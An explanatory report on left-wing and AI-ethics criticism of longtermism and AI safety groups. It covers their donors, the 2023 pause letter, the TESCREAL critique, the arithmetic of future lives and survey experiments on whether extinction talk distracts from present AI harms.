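# Progressive and AI-ethics criticism of longtermism, and what it has cost AI safety advocates

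## Who are the critics, and whom do they criticise?

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future, including people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. It is one source of the worry that artificial intelligence could end human life, and since about 2022 it has met sustained criticism from the American left. The critics include researchers who study the harm AI systems do now through discrimination, surveillance or exploited labour, as well as progressive writers. They argue that work on AI extinction risk grows out of a suspect ideology, draws attention away from people AI already harms, and serves technology billionaires. The organisations they criticise want new AI laws, for which they need support from legislators, civil-rights groups and unions, many of whom share the critics' politics.

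### Effective altruism and the safety groups

Longtermism took shape largely within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide where money and work do the most good. Its members first focused on global poverty. Many later turned to pandemics, nuclear war and above all advanced AI, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a September 2026 guide to the factions.

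The idea of existential risk connects the concern with poverty to the concern with AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Suppose that a trillion people could still live if humanity survives. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million then saves, on average, a million lives, which few charities could match among people alive today. Much of the dispute is about whether anyone should reason this way. But the fear of AI does not depend on this calculation. Someone with no interest in the distant future still has reason enough to want to prevent an AI from killing everyone within a few decades, because the victims would include people alive today.

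Safety groups are organisations whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. They worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in most or all domains, and about whether people could control it. Some identify with effective altruism and others do not, but many draw on the same few donors.

### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had given more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014. A fast-growing share goes to AI. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for technical AI safety, security and the training of new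 people in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and, if the year goes to plan, over $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose compiler often had to guess from public information, lists Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, as the next largest funder in 2025, with about $60 million.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, gives mainly through a grant process called the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round, and it lists Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as the source of many of its grants. Recipients include METR, which measures how much AI models can do on their own, and PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful systems. A few people who made fortunes in technology therefore fund a large part of this work, but that does not establish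 whether they also steer it.

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another major donor for a short time. He publicly supported effective altruism, paid for AI safety work through a charitable fund and spent heavily on a Democratic primary in Oregon in 2022. FTX collapsed that November and the grants stopped. A jury convicted him the following year on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. Texas Public Radio still listed him among the movement's high-profile supporters in 2026.

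### The AI-ethics researchers

AI-ethics researchers concentrate on harms that AI already causes, such as facial recognition that works worse for some groups than others, hiring software that repeats old prejudices, mass surveillance, and the poorly paid work behind the products. The best known is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She left the company in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

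That paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", came out in 2021. Gebru wrote it with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and with Margaret Mitchell, who had also overseen ethical AI research at Google. The title refers to their argument that a language model strings words together according to probabilities drawn from its training text, without understanding what they mean. The four warned that such a model can produce harmful or misleading text, and that its fluency can lead people to imagine a mind behind it. The second warning helps explain their impatience with talk of machine takeover, which looks to them like the same error and one that flatters the companies selling the product.

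In 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). The AI Now Institute in New York presses policymakers on related concerns, particularly the power of the largest technology companies. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later grouped longtermism with six other movements under the acronym TESCREAL.

### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It also wanted new regulators, independent audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to distinguish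 synthetic media from real. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing award, computing's highest honour. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

The institute cited a dozen works in a footnote to support its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The Stochastic Parrots paper came first in the list, which was alphabetical.

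Its four writers answered within days, in a statement on the DAIR Institute's site (2023). They called longtermism "a dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms, and said the letter did not address three of them: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and to answer for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as migrants at automated borders and the workers who filter a chatbot's worst output.

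The charge was partly fair. The letter doesn't mention exploited workers or the taking of data, but it does raise machine-made propaganda and job losses. The two sides were closer on policy than on the reasons for it. The four endorsed the letter's call for watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, and agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI.

Critics immediately raised the issue of the letter's funding. Mitchell told Reuters that it put forward "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute), and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* named the Musk Foundation as a major donor. The foundation gave €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor that year, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Two months after the letter,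 a one-sentence statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that its more than 350 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, but also the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose industry some critics already suspected of benefiting from talk of extinction.

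### How separate the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the divide between the two fields. Their main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship links among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers stay within one field. Random pairing would give about half. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a language model to select the 6,442 papers that belonged to either field. Papers that matched keywords from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the remaining 9.5% counted as mixed. They classified authors by the same rule, applied to all of each person's papers.

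The 83.1% figure describes less of the network than it seems to. Just over half of the 4,564 authors (51%) count as mixed, because a single keyword from the other list is enough to classify them that way. Roytburg and Miller also report the share for each camp: 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Those two percentages combine to exactly 83.1% if one leaves out every link to a mixed author. On that reading, the headline figure covers only people who use keywords from one list, and it excludes those most likely to connect the two camps.

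Another of their tests shows a milder separation. Of all possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% are connected by a chain of at most five co-authorships, compared with an expected 21.5% if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random over the same network. The sample also leaves out preprints and journals, and people can read each other closely without writing a paper together.

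Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined what AI-ethics and AI-safety researchers write about each other. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI-ethics conferences and half on safety. In this classification, 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field. Attempts to discredit the other side made up 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers. These figures are rough, because when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked a subset by hand, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first, and they changed some of their own after reading its reasoning. Still, ethics researchers try to discredit the other side more often, though researchers on both sides rarely do so in scholarly papers. The dispute takes place mostly in open letters, in the press and on social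 media.

Some researchers combine the concerns of both fields. In the same set of papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count 59 that take up the other field's positions and join its concerns to their own, against 32 that set out to discredit it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, treat the two camps as stereotypes that hide disagreement within each and much common ground on regulation. They do find a real underlying disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers tend to think that uncontrollable systems will eventually be possible, while ethics researchers put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Much of the ill feeling follows from this, because raising money to fight the danger looks deluded or dishonest to people who think it negligible, and mocking it looks reckless to people who think it serious.

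### Idea, organisation, donor

Critics of safety groups may reject the idea that AI could cause extinction, the organisations that promote the idea, or the donors who fund those organisations. People were making all three objections well before the pause letter. A 2019 Vox column on democratic socialists and effective altruists quoted the writer Elmo Keep, who rejected the idea itself, dismissing AI doomsday arguments as the stuff of "stoned freshmen". The columnist took the arguments seriously, but added that it did not help that Peter Thiel, a billionaire he described as a funder of the alt-right, had long supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or that its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was nearly as polarising as Thiel. Neither man's reputation affects whether the arguments are sound.

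In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors call the risks hypothetical and also say that such a letter is no surprise from a longtermist organisation. Mitchell's remark to Reuters concerns the institute's supporters. A reader who agrees with one of these points can easily end up accepting all of them.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, the independent socialist from Vermont, called for an immediate pause in AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, Texas Public Radio reported. He evidently takes the danger seriously, but his office might still not welcome a group that Dustin Moskovitz funds.

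How a safety group can respond depends on whether critics object to the idea, the organisation or the donor. Critics who find the idea absurd will think so whoever presents it, and only new evidence about AI is likely to change their minds. Those who distrust a particular organisation may back the same bill when a union proposes it. An objection to the donor can in principle be resolved by finding other money, but this is difficult because funding is so concentrated.

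### What would count as a cost

An outsider has some chance of observing four signs of lost support. A congressional office, a civil-rights group or a union can refuse to meet safety groups, decline to sign a joint letter, oppose a bill those groups favour, or attack them in public.

Refused meetings seldom leave a record, so the evidence for them comes mostly from the people who were turned away, and they may be wrong about the reason. Anyone can read a signature list, but a missing name means little unless the organisers disclose whom they asked to sign. Opposition to a bill is more informative because opponents often give their reasons in a letter or speech. Public attacks are the easiest evidence to find and to overrate. For example, the four researchers who condemned the pause letter endorsed some of its proposals in the same statement.

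A safety group may also lose support for reasons unrelated to this criticism. A legislator may find a bill badly drafted, or fear that it would slow American companies while Chinese ones continue. Some people doubt the more dramatic forecasts because they expect AI to develop like earlier technologies. Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman also founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports pro-AI candidates and campaigns against advocates of regulation. The Trump administration attacks effective altruism from the right.

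A refusal therefore counts as an effect of the progressive criticism only if evidence connects the two. For example, the person who refused may have cited the safety group's ideology or donors at the time. Stronger evidence would be an office or union that turned away a safety group proposing a measure, then supported the same measure when somebody else proposed it.

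## What does the TESCREAL critique claim, and does it hold up?

Gebru and Torres made their fullest case against longtermism in "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks, because of seven overlapping ideologies that share founders, funders and an origin in the eugenics movement. Their argument therefore covers the companies that build AI at least as much as the groups that warn against it, and it is debatable whether the two should be grouped together.

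The acronym began as shorthand. Torres, who spent years in the longtermist community before turning against it, said the paper had become unmanageable because they kept having to list the affiliations of the same few people. Torres gave this explanation in a 2023 public conversation with Gebru, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, and used Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, as an example. Bostrom is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruism organisation.

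### The seven ideologies

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to the paper, introduces the seven ideologies in roughly the order they emerged.

- Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to re-engineer their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- Extropianism, a libertarian kind of transhumanism with its own institute from 1988, looks to technology and free markets for limitless growth in intelligence, order and lifespan.
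- Singularitarianism is the expectation that an AI able to improve itself will overtake humanity and change the world too fast for anyone to follow.
- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is the hope that our posthuman descendants will spread through space and rebuild the universe to suit themselves.
- Rationalism, in this sense, is the outlook of a community around the blog LessWrong, whose members study probability and bias in order to reason better and often conclude that AI matters most.
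- Effective altruism carries the same habit of calculation into charity.
- Longtermism, in its strong form, ranks the long-run future above almost anything that happens today.

### From eugenics to AGI

The argument starts with Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. He wanted to improve the human stock by getting people he considered fit to have more children and those he considered unfit to have fewer. California sterilised people on this reasoning from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. The second came with genetic engineering, which raised the prospect of changing human traits within one generation and by private choice.

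Transhumanism connects the two waves. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Torres describes the step from eugenics to transhumanism as a natural one, because someone who believed selective breeding or technology could produce the best possible human beings would see no reason not to go on and create a superior species.

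Gebru and Torres also claim that the attitudes of the first wave survived. Globaia lists much of their evidence. In 1996 leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call the movement racist. In 2002 Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest, in a list of existential risks, although he added that other developments would make this irrelevant long before evolution had much effect. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ below 120. The system also rated people who worked on poverty or climate change low and those who worked on AI highest.

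The critique also points to links through people and money. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute, and he, Musk and Tallinn were early backers of the AI company DeepMind. Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. FTX and its sister firm supplied $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised early on. Some of the links are looser. Globaia's funding list includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy to Musk's company xAI, but according to the small print, the recipient was the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

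According to Gebru and Torres, all seven ideologies also hold that AGI will either abolish disease, poverty and death or destroy humanity. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of an AGI whose goals do not match ours, but he still thought that people should build one whose goals do. Gebru said in the Truthdig conversation that members of these groups give themselves both important jobs, creating the good machine and protecting everyone from the bad one.

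TESCREAL critics treat talk of safety as a way of evading accountability. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, quotes their charge that companies pursuing AGI can call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they make unsafe products and centralise power. OpenAI is the obvious candidate. In 2023 it announced a team to stop superintelligence from causing human extinction, and *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for the company's filters.

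Gebru and Torres propose building systems for defined tasks, such as detecting a crop disease or translating one language. Engineers can write down what such a system must do and test whether it does it. They cannot do this for a machine that is supposed to do anything, especially when its makers disagree about what it is. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its performance at "most economically valuable work", while the standard AI textbook defines it as an algorithm that can learn and act in any environment. One of the paper's examples is Galactica, which Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems and more. Users soon got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

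### The arithmetic of future lives

Gebru remembers hearing the longtermist calculation more than ten years before the paper and thinking it was ridiculous. An acquaintance back from an effective altruism conference had told her that even a tiny chance of a hostile superintelligence deserved priority over everything else, because so many people would live in the future.

Bostrom's figure is far larger than the trillion future people in the earlier example. He estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ future lives (a one followed by 58 zeros), most of them lived by digital people inside computers. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10⁴⁰, an amount nobody could ever measure.

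10⁵⁸ × 10⁻⁴⁰ = 10¹⁸ lives

The project then saves, on average, a billion billion lives, or 125 million times the number of people alive today. Rescuing every living person from certain death would count for less than lowering the risk by one in 10⁴⁸. Torres compares the estimate with the 1.3 billion people who live in multidimensional poverty, who are too few to affect the sum.

The argument doesn't depend on digital people, though they make it easy to mock. If 8 billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 80 years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 100 million lives on average. Anyone who objects to that conclusion has to object to the method of multiplying small probabilities by huge numbers of future lives.

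There are two obvious objections to the method. First, it counts a person who is never born as a loss comparable to a death. Many people reject that because nobody exists to suffer the loss. Torres says that studying population ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with such questions, was one reason for leaving longtermism. Second, the method lets an enormous number make up for any probability, however small. Philosophers call such arguments Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising a vast reward that the stranger almost certainly cannot deliver.

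In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, the writer Ozy Brennan addresses the second point. Brennan says that longtermist philosophers mostly regard Pascal's mugging as a paradox to escape from, and that people who change careers because of AI do so because they expect it to become dangerous within decades. That seems right as a description of the people, but Gebru and Torres did not invent the doctrine they attack. In 2019 the Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, arguing for strong longtermism, wrote that in judging actions we may often ignore their effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. Defenders of longtermism usually answer with the weaker view that the future is one important consideration among several, which is much easier to defend.

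The same multiplication works for living people alone. Take a 1% chance, chosen only for illustration, that AI kills everyone alive.

0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million expected deaths

A law that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save, on average, 8 million people who are already alive.

Unlike the longtermist calculation, this one depends heavily on the probability of extinction. If that probability is one in a billion, the expected number of deaths is eight, and almost any other cause deserves public money more. AI-ethics researchers who put the chance near zero therefore have no reason to change their minds. Brennan concludes that the disagreement with Torres is about facts and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan's test case is climate change, which the philosopher Toby Ord gives a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. That risk ought to make longtermists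 care about climate change more than other people do, and they put AI first only because they think it is the larger threat.

Brennan goes slightly too far, because the philosophy does affect how long a delay someone would accept. About 60 million people die each year, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent some of those deaths. For anyone who counts only living people, a halt of several decades could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Those deaths are negligible compared with 10⁵⁸ future lives, so longtermism can justify much greater sacrifices to prevent a disaster.

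Torres's most serious fear is about those sacrifices. Torres read the history of utopian movements that turned violent and found that many had combined a vision of paradise with the belief that good ends justify harmful means. Longtermism has both. Brennan replies that philosophers of every school discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that effective altruists have rarely acted on theirs. 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, consistently advises against harmful jobs. Sam Bankman-Fried is a difficult case for this reply, since he became rich in order to give the money away and stole from his customers. Brennan says that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil. Bankman-Fried's case shows that the danger is real, but one man's crime is weak evidence about what thousands of other effective altruists believe.

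### Does a eugenic origin discredit a belief?

Brennan's essay barely discusses eugenics, the subject of the paper's subtitle. The historical claim is well supported for transhumanism, given Huxley's part in both the eugenics and transhumanist movements. The interest in heredity has also continued, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos. The connection is much fainter for effective altruism, whose founders began with global poverty. Gebru half conceded this in the Truthdig conversation. She said that the later letters of the acronym need not involve transhumanism, although longtermists seemed to her very like transhumanists, and that all seven shared the wish to maximise some quantity of value. Ideas can be similar in this way without having a common origin.

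Even if the TESCREAL family tree is right in every detail, it does not show that the ideas in it are wrong. Logicians call rejecting a claim because of its origin the genetic fallacy. Galton, for example, developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which researchers now use to show that hiring software discriminates. His views on breeding do not invalidate their results, because anyone can check the calculations. Likewise, Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society has no bearing on whether people could keep control of a machine more capable than themselves.

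A community's origins can still be evidence of its present habits. If an organisation tried out a scoring system that penalised people for an ordinary IQ, outsiders have good reason to doubt its judgement about whose interests matter. The same goes for Torres's finding that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, the American writer best known for his claims about race and intelligence. This evidence would be just as damaging without any link to Galton. It counts against particular people and institutions, and against others who worry about AI only to the extent that those people and institutions are typical of them.

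Some of the best-known people who warn of extinction did not come from the TESCREAL movements. Gebru says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio belonged to these circles in earlier years. She traces Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and compares the whole phenomenon to a secular religion. She may be right about how Bengio came to his belief, but he and Hinton have given reasons for it that critics have to answer separately.

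Opponents of the critique can trace its origins too. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about apocalypse and paradise to arguments among twentieth-century theologians about whether a golden age would precede the return of Christ. The language may come from there, but that would not make Gebru and Torres's description of OpenAI any less accurate.

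A limited version of the historical claim holds up. Eugenicists developed transhumanism, and transhumanists were prominent both in making AGI a research goal and in the early study of AI extinction risk. Goertzel, who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, said his aim was "transhuman AGI". It is much harder to show that these ideas still drive the race to build AGI. They may well explain why a few people founded DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, when most of the field thought the goal eccentric. But after ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, companies had commercial reason enough to want a competing product. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not share the worldviews in the bundle. Those people may simply want to make money or do interesting work.

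### One label for opposite camps

Gebru and Torres count both Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky as part of the TESCREAL bundle, although the two disagree about whether to slow AI down. Andreessen thinks that doing so will lead to deaths, while Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt because he thinks that AGI built with present knowledge will kill everyone. Andreessen has even accepted the name, and for a time his Twitter profile included the word "TESCREAList" (Torres 2023, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*).

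Gebru and Torres have an answer to the objection that TESCREAL groups opposing camps together. They argue that effective altruists and accelerationists, as those who want to speed up AI call themselves, both expect AGI to arrive and transform everything, and both hope for a future in which people live indefinitely, merge with machines and settle space. In their view, the camps differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone first. DAIR, Gebru's institute, has a page called *The TESCREAL Bundle* that quotes Torres's judgement that the two camps' visions of the future are "more or less identical".

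Brennan grants a large part of this. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen can argue at all because they agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would likewise see Republicans and Democrats as similar, since both believe in elections and equal laws. An outsider who wants to understand Silicon Valley needs to know about such assumptions, and the acronym helps.

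Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Brennan says it is not uncommon for an effective altruist to worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist, but gives no figures. Gebru and Torres's evidence can't settle the matter either, because it consists largely of the affiliations and writings of prominent people. To find out, a researcher would have to ask a broad sample of people who work on AI safety which of the seven they accept.

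James Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh attack the TESCREAL label from the left. Hughes has a stake in transhumanism's reputation, since he directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom in 2004. In their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they argue that critics have tied several different philosophies into one reactionary bundle and presented it as the project of a Silicon Valley elite. They think this resembles a conspiracy theory and leads to lazy scholarship because it treats a complicated set of people and ideas as a single thing. They want the left to correct the philosophies' flaws and offer its own hopeful account of technology. They returned to this theme in *Are we living in fast times*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, which also covered the limits of "bourgeois futurism".

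The word "conspiracy" is unfair to the 2024 paper, because Gebru and Torres rely on published writings and known investments and do not allege a secret plan. Hughes and Sennesh are more convincing when they say that the label treats many things as one. Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, describes a single movement that dates from the early 1990s. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, presents the bundle as the intellectual root of the AI safety movement. Gebru and Torres set out to explain why companies build AGI, but other writers who take up their term can end up criticizing the people who want those companies regulated.

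*Whose Safety?* also makes a more specific claim that is easier to test, which is that fear of an apocalypse drives members of the bundle to develop AGI before anyone else does. This fits some of them well. Musk signed the pause letter and founded his own AI company within months. Gebru calls him consistent, because he warns of disaster whenever somebody else controls the leading laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who feared what others would build. The claim does not fit Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build AGI, or the campaigners at PauseAI.

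The TESCREAL critique accurately describes a social network of founders, philosophers and donors who attended the same events, funded the same institutions and imagined a similar future. It becomes unreliable when critics use it to infer a particular person's beliefs or goals from their associates. Believing that AGI is possible reveals little about someone's politics, just as believing that nuclear weapons work doesn't show whether someone supports disarmament.

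### What follows for policy

The charge of using safety language to evade accountability applies best to companies. OpenAI sells products and can gain if people think about a future superintelligence instead of its contractors' working conditions. A non-profit that builds no AI has no such products to defend. Gebru and Torres could still say that its warnings draw attention away from present harms or suit its donors, but those are separate claims that need their own evidence.

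Their engineering argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and is stronger for it. Nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything that people will ask of it. Evaluators such as METR can test it for particular dangers, but passing those tests provides little evidence about the uses they left out. Still, a defined task does not make a system harmless. Facial recognition and hiring software have narrow jobs, and both are among AI-ethics researchers' standard examples of harm. A narrow job does give researchers something to measure, which is how they were able to show the disparities in facial recognition.

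Building only narrow tools would also mean losing whatever good a general system might do. Brennan accuses Torres of ignoring such losses and of rejecting technological progress altogether, citing calls to slow or halt innovation and to end economic growth. That may be a fair objection to Torres's wider views, but it doesn't apply to the paper's remedy, since translation software and crop-disease detectors are new technology too.

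The 2024 paper offers little reason to oppose what the more radical safety groups propose. Gebru and Torres ask researchers to stop trying to build AGI, and Yudkowsky wants governments to make them stop. Torres, by Brennan's account, also supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one. These people dislike one another and disagree about why AGI is dangerous, but a legislator fully convinced by the paper would have good grounds to vote for a ban on building it.

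## Does attention to existential risk take attention or money from present harms?

The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention, money or regulation given to present harms, meaning damage that AI systems now in use do to identifiable people. Someone can make this argument without having an opinion on eugenics or the philosophy of Silicon Valley. It is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

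### One argument, four claims

This worry predates ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote about a "blind spot in AI research" in *Nature* in 2016. Participants in the 2022 interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract from pressing issues. One said that the vivid scenarios in Nick Bostrom's and Max Tegmark's books are easy to talk about but not necessarily the greatest risk.

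The argument became common in June 2023, within weeks of the one-sentence statement on extinction. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, said that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention" in the debate over what regulation should solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today". That month, *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It ended by calling fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive" and asking for serious discussion of actual risks, in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in a reply.

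The most specific complaint came from Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League after finding that facial recognition worked badly on dark-skinned women. She said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Few proponents of the distraction argument explained how the distraction would happen. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers tried to in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They wrote that people and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Both points are true, but they don't show that worry about extinction takes attention from AI's present harms. It might take time from climate change or sport instead, and it might also lead people who had never thought about AI to read about biased hiring software.

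The argument contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
- **Press coverage.** Stories about extinction take the place of stories about present harms.
- **Funding.** Money goes to safety work that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms.
- **Lawmakers' time.** Legislators and officials spend hours on future catastrophes that they would otherwise have spent on present harms.

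All four compare the world with one in which fewer people talked about extinction. Growth in concern about biased software since 2023, for example, would not refute the argument, because concern might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. An experiment can measure the effect of such talk on individual readers, but researchers have to infer its effect on newspapers, foundations and parliaments from weaker evidence.

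### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested the first claim with 10,800 people. Participants were recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

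Participants in three of the four groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to human existence, one only about its present harms, and one only about its benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

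Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. To look for distraction, Hoes and Gilardi had them rate whether AI is capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. They asked only about capability in the first experiment. After realising that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and about all three in the third.

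The table shows how each rating changed among people who read the existential headlines. *p* is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (*p* < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (*p* = 0.01) |
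| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (*p* = 0.25) |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (*p* < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (*p* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

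As expected, people who read headlines about extinction thought AI more capable of causing it. They did not think AI less capable of causing present harms, and in the first experiment they thought it more capable. In the third experiment, participants rated AI much more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and rated present harms much more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

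One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The adjusted *p* only just missed the usual threshold. If the effect were real, it would be roughly the kind of distraction that critics describe. In the third experiment, a month later, Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question on a larger sample and found a small rise. Judging by the estimate and its unadjusted *p* of 0.45, that result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This leaves room for a small distraction effect, but hardly for one as large as the second experiment found.

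Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from the experiments than the results support. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents them as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the announcement by the University of Zurich, where she and Gilardi work, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

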